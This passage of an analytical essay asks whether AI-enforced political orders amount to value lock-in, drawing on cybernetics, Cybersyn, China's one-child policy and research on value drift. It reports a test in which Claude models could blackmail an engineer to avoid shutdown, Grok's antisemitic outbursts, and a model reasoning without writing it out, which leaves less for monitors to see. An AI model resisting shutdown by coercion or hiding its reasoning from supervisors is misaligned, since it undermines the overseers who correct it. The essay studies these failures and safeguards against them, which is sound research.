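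Frozen rules have the opposite effect. If a constitution forbade two of the four responses, the minimum number of outcomes would rise from two to four. The ban may be well worth it, since most people would want a constitution to forbid some responses to a famine. But the founders would have to compensate with larger reserves or more responses of other kinds.

Ashby also applied the law to dictators, writing that it limited Hitler's power to regulate Germany to that of one man, although people commonly said his control was total. He added that the future would have to test this. A ruler with millions of loyal AI agents would not face the same limit, which is an important difference between the proposed AI-run orders and past dictatorships.

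The law of requisite variety is a theorem about tables, as Ashby stressed, so no experiment can refute it. For the same reason, the law alone cannot show that a frozen order would fail. To show that, someone would also have to find out how many kinds of disturbance the order faced and which responses worked.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

If a policy could kill people by failing, it is better to test it on a model first. Conant and Ashby went further and argued that good regulation requires a model.

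Conant and Ashby's proof defines the best regulator as the one that makes outcomes most predictable, or gives them the lowest entropy. Suppose a regulator's responses to the same drought sometimes lead to rationing and sometimes to imports. It could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore gets only one outcome from each state of the system, and the simplest version of it takes only one action in each state. That version's actions depend only on the state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call this relationship a model.

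This is much less than their title suggests. They concede that other regulators could do equally well without being models, though they would be "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that a regulator that merely copied the system's state would count as a model of it. The proof also assumes that the regulator already knows that state perfectly.

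Wentworth proves a narrower result with a more meaningful kind of model. The result applies to a regulator that receives information in stages, can store only as much as it needs, and learns later which of many different problems it has to solve. To make the best possible decisions, such a regulator has to store its best estimate of the probability of each state of the system. A government preparing for unknown emergencies is in roughly this position, although an AI with cheap storage could keep far more information than it needed.

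Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as information arrives. But these beliefs can be trivial, and they are partly the observer's way of describing the machine. A thermostat can keep a room warm without a model of the weather, and Pickering points out that the homeostat had no model of its surroundings either. An AI-run order would probably need good models because blind trials can do so much damage, but the theorem does not prove this.

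The 1970 proof defines successful regulation as making outcomes predictable, which is an odd standard for governments. A state whose harvest failed every year would meet it, because its harvests would be perfectly predictable. Conant and Ashby also mention measuring how often the outcome is good, but then somebody has to decide which outcomes are good.

### Beer's five systems

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, tried to turn Ashby's ideas into a design for organisations. In *The Viable System Model*, Beer (1989) claims that anything that can exist independently, from a person to a state, has five interacting parts. He planned to apply the model to Chile's nationalised industries in the early 1970s. The table follows the idealised plan that Medina, a historian of technology, reconstructs in a Spanish-language article.

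| Part | Job | Planned counterpart in Chilean industry |
|---|---|---|
| System One | Does the work | Committees for sectors such as textiles and steel |
| System Two | Passes on information and coordinates | Telex network and data processing |
| System Three | Runs daily operations | General managers of the state development corporation |
| System Four | Looks outward and plans ahead | Planning staff, with an economic simulator and an operations room |
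| System Five | Sets the overall purpose | Head of the corporation |

The model is recursive, so each sector has five systems of its own, as does each factory within it. Problems move up a level only if the lower level cannot solve them in time. This is how Beer satisfies the requirement of requisite variety, since no head office could have a response to every fault in every factory.

Only System Five gives the organisation an identity, and Beer found it very hard to say who belonged in it. He had assumed that President Salvador Allende was System Five for Chile as a whole, but Allende told him that it was the people. A frozen order would instead put a fixed text in System Five, with machines to interpret it.

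Beer also wrote that when System Four is missing, the people in System Five, who have usually been promoted from daily operations, go back to solving operational problems. The organisation can still react to events, but it cannot plan or judge. An AI-run order could end up like this if its machines became so good at correcting deviations that nobody thought about anything else.

Beer admitted that nobody could prove such a model and relied on his experience that organisations kept fitting it. That is weak support for a scheme that can describe a cell, a steelworks and a nation. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *Cybernetics* (1996) that control in animals, machines and societies is alike only in very general ways, such as needing feedback and a channel to carry information.

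### Cybersyn in Chile

Beer got his chance because Allende's elected socialist government was nationalising companies faster than it could learn to manage them. In *Project Cybersyn*, Medina describes how Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old official, wrote to Beer in July 1971. The system they designed with a Chilean team had four parts: a telex network linking factories to a central computer, a program that looked for unusual changes in production figures, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room where officials would see the results and make decisions.

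In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike against the government. Officials used the network to find out which roads were open and to send the available trucks and fuel where they were most needed. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. Medina credits it with helping the government survive.

Shalizi is more sceptical in *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of notes based largely on Medina's book. He points out that this coordination does not seem to have used the statistical program or the operations room. The strike ended with a political compromise in which Allende brought generals into his cabinet, although the network probably gave him more time and a better bargaining position.

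Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect. The strike cut industrial output by about 9%. He used a model to predict the damage to each of 20 sectors, and the four that the government gave priority did better than predicted, by an average of 17 index points. A gap this large between priority and other sectors would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive. The benefits were concentrated in sectors with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and army help with distribution, any of which might explain them. Food and drink, where coordination mattered most, had no measurable protection.

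The rest of Cybersyn remained unfinished or unused. By May 1973 the project covered more than a hundred firms, about 27% of the nationalised industries. Firms sent their figures only once a day, and Shalizi concludes that the results came back too late to give early warning of problems. He found no sign that any decision-maker had consulted the simulator. The operations room had seven chairs and futuristic screens, but designers drew its charts by hand, and it never went into regular service.

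Beer's plan to let each factory try to solve its own problems first also broke down. When the program detected something unusual, the staff told the factory and its superiors at the same time. This safeguard for local freedom depended on officials waiting to look at information they already had. An AI-run order could build the waiting period into its software, but whoever controlled the software could remove it.

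Cybersyn never ran the whole loop from measurement to correction, so it was hardly a test of homeostatic government. Any modern company could avoid the difficulties that came from using 1970s computers, but others would remain. When the truck owners struck again in August 1973, the network could show where the trucks were but could not stop people from attacking them. Flores had already concluded that it could not deal with inflation, falling copper prices or the threat of violence. A military coup ended both the government and the project on 11 September.

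### China's one-child policy

China applied control theory to a larger problem and for much longer. In the 1970s Song Jian, a missile guidance specialist, came across European work that treated population growth as a control problem. His group had access to computers, which were rare in China, and used them to project the population a century ahead at different birth rates. They projected more than 4 billion people by 2080 if women kept having three children each. The group considered about 700 million ideal and calculated that couples would have to stop at one child to reach that number.

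The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that these projections persuaded China's leaders partly because missile scientists had great prestige, while the Cultural Revolution had badly damaged the social sciences. The equations treated the birth rate as something the state could set. They left out how villagers who depended on sons in old age would respond, and what officials would do to make them comply, including forced abortions and sterilisations. Song may have provided the justification more than the idea, since officials were already promoting one-child families in 1979, before his group published its projections.

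China's fertility had fallen from almost six children per woman in 1970 to under three in 1979, before the one-child policy became national. By the early 1990s it was below 2.1, the level at which a population eventually stops growing. The government made some exceptions, such as allowing many rural couples a second child if the first was a girl, but it did not let all couples have two children until 2016. The population began to shrink in 2022.

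Unreliable birth data helped China's one-child policy survive. The 2000 census implied a rate of about 1.2 children per woman, but officials suspected that parents were hiding births and kept using a figure of about 1.8. Their suspicion was reasonable, because parents did hide births to avoid fines. The policy had therefore damaged the data that officials needed to judge it. Hundreds of thousands of family-planning workers also had a reason to defend the policy, since their jobs depended on it.

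An AI-run order with honest data and no jobs to protect might have stopped the policy twenty years earlier, depending on which quantity it was trying to control. If its target was a fertility rate of about 2, it would have relaxed the policy in the 1990s. But it would have continued if it was aiming for Song's 700 million people, because the population was well over a billion.

### Governing machines in 1948 and now

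The idea of a governing machine is almost as old as cybernetics. In December 1948 Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed the mathematician Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. He imagined a machine that would gather information about production and public opinion and work out how people were likely to behave, making the state the best-informed player in every game. Dubarle found this somewhat attractive because politicians were doing so badly, but he feared a world state that kept the masses happy on average by deliberately treating some of them unjustly. In Ashby's terms, average happiness would be the essential variable, and nothing would protect people whose own happiness fell below it.

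Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that such machines were far too crude to take power themselves. He worried more that a small group would use them to control everyone else, or that leaders would adopt political methods as narrow as a machine's. He also thought a machine could not cope with the variety of human life unless a society had already made its members much alike. He considered "know-what", or knowing what our purposes should be, more important than knowing how to achieve them. His point about crudeness is now out of date, but his fear about who would use the machines fits a dominant institution very well.

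Governments have so far given AI much smaller roles. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to link the country's laws with court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest amendments. Officials hoped to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. This resembles a feedback loop for legislation, but people still decide which effects count as problems and whether to change the law.

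In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella, which was supposed to keep corruption out of public contracts. The president's decree made Rama responsible for Diella. That December, a court placed the head of the state agency that developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts. The allegations were not about Diella, but the people who run such an agency can influence the software's data and instructions.

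### Who sets the target?

A regulator corrects deviations from a target, but it does not check whether the target is right. Throughout *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby assumed that "outside considerations" had already determined the goal. A thermostat can keep an incubator warm or a refrigerator cold, and it works just as well if somebody has chosen the wrong temperature.

Suppose an order guarantees everyone 100 litres of water a day. The climate gets hotter, people need more, and some of them fall ill even though the supply never misses its target. The order could do better by regulating its targets too, for example by raising the water target whenever more than 2% of people were ill. Similarly, tying China's one-child policy to a measure such as the ratio of workers to pensioners would have prevented some of its harm.

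But somebody chose the 2%, and chose to measure illness rather than, say, how free people felt. Another loop could adjust the 2% by some other standard, but that standard would need its own loop, and so on without end.

Founders could stop this regress by fixing the highest standard permanently, which is what a frozen core does. A broad standard such as human welfare would need correction less often than a water ration, but it would be harder to measure, so the machines would have more freedom to decide what it meant. The founders could instead let living people set the highest standard, as Allende wanted, but then people could change the core. The founders could also let several loops correct each other, with none above the others, but then all the standards might gradually drift.

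Natural selection sets the target temperature for animals' bodies, because species whose bodies kept to a fatal temperature died out. But it selects targets for survival, not for how good life is under them.

Defenders of an AI-run order can fairly answer that human governments also manage without an ultimate standard. Those governments do so partly by leaving open what the standard should be. From 2004, a group of Chinese demographers petitioned their government to relax the one-child policy, because it was ageing the population and leaving parents with too few children to support them. Song's population target included neither concern. The government took more than a decade to change the policy, but it was free to decide that the target itself had been a mistake.

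## Adapting to new conditions without changing goals

China's leaders could decide that a population target had been a mistake, but the machines running a frozen order could not abandon its core. They would still have to work out what that core required in conditions the order's founders never saw. To do this they would have to learn about those conditions, and learning might change their goals or how they interpreted their rules. If they avoided that risk by learning nothing, they would eventually mishandle a new kind of shock.

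### A guarantee of work when machines do all the work

Suppose the founders guarantee work for everyone at a time when people need jobs to earn a living. Two centuries later, machines do every job better and more cheaply. The order could invent billions of pointless jobs, ban some of the machines, or pay everyone an income on the grounds that the founders really cared about livelihoods. The founders never had to choose between these readings, because in their day a job provided money, status and something to do all at once.

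Error correction can preserve the exact wording of the guarantee, but it cannot determine how that wording should be interpreted. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction does not protect against changes that arise when a machine correctly processes new information.

One proposal is to store minds as well as texts. Readers of the Bible cannot ask its writers about later technologies. An AI system could discuss hundreds of unusual cases with the founders while they were alive and keep enough data about them to predict their views on new ones. If human brains could be copied into software, the order could even store the founders themselves. This would help a great deal with the guarantee of work if the founders had said whether they preferred people to be idle and comfortable or busy and poor. But the AI could not report a preference they never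 formed. If half of them had cared about income and half about discipline, it would have to invent part of its ruling.

The concepts in a rule can also become unclear. If engineers learned to copy people into software, someone would have to decide whether a copy counted as part of "everyone". Finnveden and colleagues think such shifts in meaning are especially hard to handle, because an AI's goals depend on its other concepts.

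### Immortality and stable values

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that immortal AI systems would have stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change a lot, as do those of individual people within a lifetime. Software is also immortal, but it changes and rots. Hanson sees many good reasons to doubt that advanced AI would keep its values in a separate module that learning would not touch, as some writers expect.

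Today's AI fits Hanson's view fairly well. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes the character traits of language models as "highly fluid and liable to change unexpectedly". For example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, for a short time sometimes called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

One reply to Hanson is that the causes of value change in people and human institutions may not apply to AI. Finnveden and colleagues list hunger, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments as things that change people's values. They think at least some of these responses evolved because they helped our ancestors, and that developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could reduce or remove such responses in AI. Firms and nations also change because new people join them and rivals put pressure on them, but a dominant institution staffed by copies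 of one AI need not face either.

This reply works well for hunger and ageing but less well for new information, since a government that never responded to new information could not govern. Hanson is right that immortality is not enough. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards for an institution whose individual AI systems sometimes drift. They do not rely on immortality alone, or on a separate module for values.

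### Asking the original

The main safeguard is to consult an unchanged copy of the original AI, as in MacAskill's proposal. When a new kind of case comes up, the order starts a fresh copy, tells it only what it needs to know and asks for a ruling. The systems that do the daily work try to follow the rulings this process would produce, and the order often resets them to a tested state.

A copy from two centuries ago would have to learn how an economy without human workers functions before it could rule on the guarantee of work. It might rule differently if its briefing began with people's boredom than if it began with their freedom. The order of the arguments should not affect the ruling, so Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways and letting them compare their views.

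The order could then take a majority vote, which removes nearly all random misreadings, as it does random errors in stored data. But voting cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes. If one new case in 1,000 contains an argument that leads every copy to the same lasting reinterpretation, the chance of getting through 1,000 new cases without such a reinterpretation is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. For a 90% chance of getting through a million cases, the risk per case would have to be about 1 in 9.5 million.

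The order might notice and reverse most reinterpretations. If it reversed 99 out of 100, its chance of getting through 1,000 cases would rise to 99%, but the chance would fall back to 37% over 100,000 cases.

To catch such changes, Finnveden and colleagues propose having less-informed copies supervise better-informed ones. If a less-informed copy heard an accurate summary of a ruling and was confident that it broke a rule that was never meant to be broken, the order would treat the ruling as drift. This should work against obvious betrayals, but it is less reliable when the better-informed copy has good reasons that do not fit into a summary. For example, a copy that knew only an economy of human workers might insist that paying people to stay at home violated the guarantee of work. If the less-informed copy always prevailed, the order could never act on anything that took long study to appreciate,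 but allowing other copies to overrule it would let some drift through. Finnveden and colleagues say that the line between drift and a proper response to new facts depends on the original goal, and that their procedure may not remove all arbitrariness.

Resetting also has a drawback, since a system that has spent ten years studying a crop disease would lose what it had learned. In long research projects, copies that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve every new idea. That would slow the work and could block ideas that are hard to explain. Finnveden and colleagues add that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too.

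### Learning less

An institution that still feared drift could restrict what its AI systems learned. If an argument repeatedly led copies of an AI system to reject the founding principles, simple filters could recognise it and block it from reaching other copies. The institution would then resolve the case with a suboptimal option that was certainly not catastrophic.

But the argument might be correct. Evidence that pointless jobs made people ill might turn every copy against the guarantee of work, but the order would need that evidence to look after its citizens' health.

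The order could go further and stop philosophical inquiry altogether. Finnveden and colleagues note that values that would prove incoherent on reflection might last simply because nobody was allowed to reflect. They also raise the possibility that institutions that thought hard enough about ethics would all end up behaving in much the same way, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to think that hard about ethics could stay different, and Finnveden and colleagues hope few would refuse.

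The most extreme option is complete stagnation, in which almost every case has a precedent. If this reduced new cases from one a year to one every thousand years, the order would take a million years, instead of a thousand, to meet its first 1,000 new cases. But it would have had very little practice in judging new cases when one did come.

Finnveden and colleagues are less confident in these safeguards than in their case for preserving information, but they think it "more likely than not" that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, though this is only weak evidence that it is possible, since nobody has built the machines involved.

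### How far trained values carry over today

AI companies already face a small version of this problem, because they cannot train a model on every situation it will encounter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a test that put versions of Anthropic's model Claude in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

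The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples cut it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits of other situations.

Training on conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice worked better. It matched the best result on the test with 3 million tokens of text instead of about 85 million, and the resulting model also did best in a broader audit of misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

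This suggests that teaching an AI the reasons for a rule prepares it for new cases better than drilling it on examples. If founders wanted a guarantee of work to stay frozen, an AI that understood their reasons for it would cope better with an economy that had no jobs, but it would also be better able to conclude that the guarantee no longer served its purpose.

Examples alone may also leave a rule open to different interpretations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. So two AI systems could learn from the same thousand rulings on the right to work and still disagree about the first case without a precedent. Founders could choose such documents to steer how an AI system interprets a rule,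 but only as far as they knew which interpretation they wanted.

Some fixes for AI failures still work under new conditions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers could already measure all ten failures, and existing measures might not detect a subtle change in how an AI understood "work".

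Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, is more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the more encouraging results, which come from unusually good training data or from failures that were already well understood.

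Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A supervisor that relied on written reasoning would therefore see less of how the model reached its decisions. Finnveden and colleagues want supervisors to inspect an AI's internal computations directly, and Lindsey's team is trying to make this practical.

Present methods are only a few years old, so they don't settle what an institution could achieve with centuries of research and no competitors to hurry it. But researchers can build a test for blackmail today, while founders could not test their AI on an economy nobody had yet imagined.

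### When people's values change and the AI's lag behind

An AI whose values never drifted could still affect how well people adapted. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero built a mathematical model of a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant.

The model represents a person's values and the values that would work best in current conditions as points in space. At each step, the person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the best values by learning from experience, and the assistant pulls them a fraction *α* of the way towards its record of what they value. That record is out of date because it moves only a fraction *λ* of the way towards the person's present values at each step. Tomašev and colleagues call *α* "alignment strength", but it measures the assistant's influence on its user.

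If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the person's values end up behind them by a distance of

(*v*/*w*)·(1 + *α*/*λ*).

Without an assistant, the lag would be *v*/*w*. With *α* and *λ* both at 0.1, the paper's defaults, the assistant doubles the lag. If the assistant learns only a tenth as fast, the lag is 11 times as long as without an assistant.

Sudden changes gave similar results in simulations. People took longer to recover when their assistants had a stronger pull, and faster-learning assistants reduced the delay. After an extreme shock, people whose assistants had a strong pull kept using them even though both the people and the assistants were badly out of date, because each person still agreed with their own assistant.

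An assistant whose record never changed would be even worse. With a pull of 0.1 and *w* at 0.05, the same equations imply that people's values would settle a third of the way from the assistant's values to the ones that suited the new conditions, and stay there.

The model contains no data on real users, and its main result follows largely from its assumptions. Its assistants can only pull people back towards their past, whereas a real one might also explain what had changed. If those explanations doubled *w*, they would cancel the doubled lag. The model also assumes that every set of conditions has values that suit it best. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that those values are morally right, and they accept that people may sometimes have a duty to resist social change.

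Founders who wanted people to keep the old values might welcome the delay. Their citizens could keep feeling worthless without a job for generations after jobs had disappeared. Assistants that updated quickly would help by following people's changing values, but a frozen order could allow this only outside its core. The assistants could learn which activities people enjoyed, but the order would have to keep its guarantee of work even if people no longer wanted it.

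## Does AI-managed adaptation count as lock-in?

A society that froze only its core rules could still change a great deal. Over two centuries, its AI systems might move cities away from a rising sea and rewrite the criminal law while enforcing the same guarantee of work. It would hardly seem frozen to someone who remembered its founding, but it might still be locked in, depending on what the term means. The writers who use "lock-in" most disagree on its definition.

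### Three definitions

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) uses lock-in to explain existential catastrophes. He sorts them by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Finnveden and colleagues quote him as saying that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change".

Finnveden and colleagues object that this definition requires us to say who is unable to make the change and what options they have. This is often difficult, especially for beings whose designers made them dislike certain changes. For example, a citizen designed to love the regime could vote against it, but never will. Their own definition depends only on whether uncertainty about the long-run outcome has fallen sharply, so it avoids this problem. But they admit it does not distinguish a rash decision to impose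 someone's current best guess from a thoughtful society that is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill calls this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone otherwise, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and they predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

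He thinks "lock-in" is hard to define as anything more than a strong form of this. The word suggests a state that nobody can leave, but some of the cases he considers central involve people who could leave and choose not to. Defining it as any state that will probably persist doesn't work well either, because a loose standard of persistence includes too much and a strict one excludes societies that keep changing within a narrow range. He also wants to include turning points after which nothing in particular stays the same. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner's system of government might later change dramatically, but which country had won could still affect the future's value.

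### Rulers who never will, and societies that go in circles

MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind to a computer in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies could close the labour camps at any time, but they never would. Under Ord's wording, this is lock-in if we consider what the prisoners can change, but perhaps not if we consider what the copies can change. Under the other two definitions, it is lock-in either way.

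Ord may be closer to the others than his wording suggests. *What is Lock-In*, a survey written for the group Formation Research, notes that his unrecoverable dystopias include one that people want because they are misguided, so the people in it are not trying to escape.

Technology could also make institutions unable to change, rather than just unwilling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI might let countries make irrevocable commitments, for instance to retaliate against an attack even if retaliation hurt them too. A ruler who did not want to change course could order AI systems to ignore any later change of mind.

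A choice can stay locked in without any ruler defending it, because reversing it is possible but too expensive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, uses "lock-in" for the processes that make choices difficult to reverse, and gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks. Parliament could still choose another width, but it would have to rebuild the network.

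Definitions that require a feature to stay constant are hard to apply to cycles. Suppose a country's output swings between 80 and 120 every twenty years and nobody can stop it. Output is never stable, but its range and its twenty-year average are. An observer could be sure that year 900,000 would bring either a boom or a slump, without knowing which. Finnveden and colleagues' definition covers this case if the feature is the pattern. Ord's covers it too, since nobody can end the swings. Imperial China had a similar pattern for a long time, in which dynasties fell but rule by emperors continued.

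### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five orders. The three answer columns follow, from left to right, Ord, Finnveden and colleagues, and MacAskill. In all five orders, by assumption, loyal machines enforce whatever is fixed and no outside power interferes. None of these writers discussed this set of cases, so the answers are inferences from their definitions.

| Case | Is it almost impossible to change? | Has uncertainty fallen sharply? | Does the founding choice have a lasting effect on the future's value? |
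|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy changes but the ruler stays | Who rules: yes for the citizens, no for a ruler who could step down | Who rules: yes. Policies: only if the ruler is predictable | Yes, if another ruler would have governed better or worse |
| One clause is unamendable | The clause: yes, if it covers something important. The rest: no | The clause: yes. The rest: no | Yes, if the clause does lasting good or harm |
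| Only a democratic procedure for change is fixed | The procedure: yes. Whatever voters can change: no | The procedure: yes. Its results: only if voters are predictable | Yes, if voters choose better or worse than the likely alternative |
| AI keeps welfare within limits and chooses the means | The limits: yes. The means: yes for people, no for the AI | Welfare: yes. The means: no, since they depend on future conditions | Yes, if other founders would have chosen different limits |
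| The target itself slowly moves | No if people can steer it, yes if nobody can | Yes if its destination is predictable, no if it wanders | Yes, if its starting point still affects where we should expect it to be |

Real unamendable clauses are much weaker than the one in the table, because people have to enforce them. The best-known example, Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, forbids amendments that affect human dignity, the division of the country into states, or the basic principles of a democratic and social federal state. Its drafters had the failure of the Weimar Republic in mind (Garlicki and Roznai 2019, *Introduction*). Article 146 still allows the German people to adopt an entirely new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether the protected core would still apply. *Eternity clause* counts such clauses in 59 of 193 written constitutions.

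A determined government can get around these clauses. Garlicki and Roznai cite Gábor Halmai's argument that the clauses would not have stopped Hungary's government from writing a new constitution, or Poland's from passing unconstitutional laws while its constitutional court stayed silent. Turkey's court used to strike down amendments that violated unamendable provisions, but it became reluctant as the governing party gained control of the judiciary. Slovakia's constitution had no such clause, but in 2019 its court found that it had an implicit core and struck down an amendment on that basis. The following year, parliament barred the court from reviewing constitutional laws. Article 79(3) has therefore probably not locked in German democracy by any of the three definitions, though it may have made democracy safer. Loyal machines would block most of these ways of getting around the clauses.

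The definitions differ most clearly when the target moves. Suppose a welfare target starts at 0, and each year the AI closes 1% of the gap between the target and an ideal of 100 that the founders chose. After 1,000 years, the target will be within 0.01 of 100. An observer could have predicted this from the start, so the outcome is locked in under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, even though the target moves every year.

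Suppose instead that the target moves one point up or down at random each year. After 10,000 years, it will typically be about 100 points from where it began, so its long-run position is not locked in. But if the founders had started it at 10 instead of 0, its expected position would be 10 points higher at every later date. If value rises in step with the target, their choice has a small, permanent effect on the future's expected value, so it meets MacAskill's test for persistence even though nobody could detect the effect in the outcome.

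A real target would probably follow what people valued, and the AI could influence those values. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which institutions shape people, people shape their AI assistants, and the assistants shape the institutions. In their model, each link makes norms change more slowly, and the resulting slowdown may be harder to escape than one person's dependence on an outdated assistant. They also find that values set centrally by developers make subcultures less distinct. These results come from a theoretical model, but they are a reason not to assume that citizens control a target just because it moves.

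### Ends, means and the ship of Theseus

The argument for calling AI-managed adaptation lock-in is that lock-in depends on who sets the target and whether anyone can revise it. Ashby's homeostat could change all its connections, but not the limits on its essential variables. Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, drew a similar distinction, according to the profile *Donald Schon (Schön)*. They used "single-loop learning" for correcting errors while keeping the same goals, as a thermostat does, and "double-loop learning" for changing the underlying norms and goals. An AI-managed order could rethink its goals for farming or transport, but it could only do single-loop learning for its core.

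*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible result, in which the values that people write into AI systems in 2026 become "petrified" while human morality keeps developing. By 2050, the systems therefore work against what people want. This is a scenario, not evidence, but it suggests a test. If nearly everyone came to reject the order's target and the target still stayed the same, the order would be closed in an important way, however many policies it had changed.

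The opposing argument is that enough change in the means changes the order itself. Suppose an order keeps measured welfare within the limits its founders set, first in a country of small farms and elected councils, then in huge cities where AI assigns everyone's work, and finally by using drugs to keep people content. Few people would call these the same political order. People care about how they are governed, so it is misleading to treat it as a mere means.

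This is a political version of the ship of Theseus. According to Plutarch, the Athenians preserved the ship by replacing its planks as they rotted, and philosophers disagreed about whether it was still the same ship. *What is Lock-In* addresses the problem by requiring a feature to stay stable only "within reasonable error bounds". By that standard, the Great Wall of China is still the same wall if 0.1% of its bricks have moved. The survey mentions the ship but says the bounds will probably never be wide enough for the paradox to arise.

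That may be too optimistic for an order meant to last a million years. If each revision replaces a random 1% of the rules, about 90% of the original rules remain after ten revisions, 37% after 100 and less than 1% after 500. A reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would never see a large change, but one who compared it with the original and allowed a 10% difference would object at the eleventh revision.

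Amendments can change real constitutions a lot. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton measured small yearly changes. If those changes compounded, about 31 years of amendments would change a constitution as much as the average replacement does. It would take longer if politicians kept amending the same clauses.

Schön's idea of "dynamic conservatism", institutions' "tendency to fight to remain the same", supports parts of both arguments. An order that redesigned its cities, schools and economy to preserve one religion would show an extreme form of this tendency. But Schön did not want to eliminate it, because people's sense of who they are depends partly on their institutions. He wanted it to operate at a level that let a system transform itself without intolerably threatening its essential functions. He observed that some firms had stopped organising themselves around particular products. A firm that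 identifies with office work rather than typewriters can sell computers instead of having to resist them.

Founders could follow this advice by freezing a broad target, such as human welfare, and leaving the rest open. Their society would be far less rigid than one that froze its tax code. The ship of Theseus argument shows that much of such a society would not be locked in, but it does not show that the target would be open to change, since the society could replace everything else and keep the same target.

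### Which feature, and for how long?

Much of this disagreement disappears once people say which feature they mean. In the order that guarantees work, the guarantee and the machines' authority are locked in, but taxes, the location of cities and the kinds of work people do are not. *Weak point in most important century lock in* gives an unusually specific definition of lock-in, based on features such as who is in power and which religions or ideologies dominate. It contrasts changes over decades, centuries or millennia with stability that could last billions of years. Under this definition, an order could lock in its rulers while its dominant religions still change.

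Whether an institution counts as locked in depends just as much on the period considered. In 1665 King Frederick III issued a law that made him absolute ruler of Denmark and Norway and declared it valid for all time. Norway replaced it with a constitution in 1814, and Denmark did so in 1849. For a farmer born in 1700, the law was effectively permanent, but 184 years is only about 0.02% of a million years.

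A short period of secure rule can lead to a much longer one. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seventeen stages would last more than a million years. If each stage had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of completing all seventeen would be about 42%. If the chance of failure started at 5% and halved at every stage, the chance of completing them all would be about 90%. Someone who had seen only the first ten years could not tell these cases apart or know whether a lock-in had begun.

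### Lock-in that might be worth having

Whether an order is locked in is a separate question from whether it is bad. Finnveden and colleagues think it could plausibly be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an order would resist coups, bribery and gradual drift, but voters could still rewrite its laws.

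An AI-managed system that allows change through fair votes or moral reflection might require some of the same procedures as one that freezes a particular religion, including loyal machines and stored copies of their goals. The two would differ in what the machines accepted as a legitimate reason to change. The founders would have to define a fair vote well enough for the machines to recognise one centuries later, when the people entitled to vote might include copied minds. A narrow definition of moral reflection could also exclude the arguments most likely to change people's minds.

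In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a related "lock-in paradox", quoted in Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, in which we need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He suggests protecting certain forms of free speech and stopping any single country from becoming too populous. Ideally, he would also have the world spend a long period, perhaps many centuries, reflecting on what is good before doing anything irreversible. He fears that without such limits, the ideologies that produced the most military power and tried to eliminate their rivals would suppress all the others.

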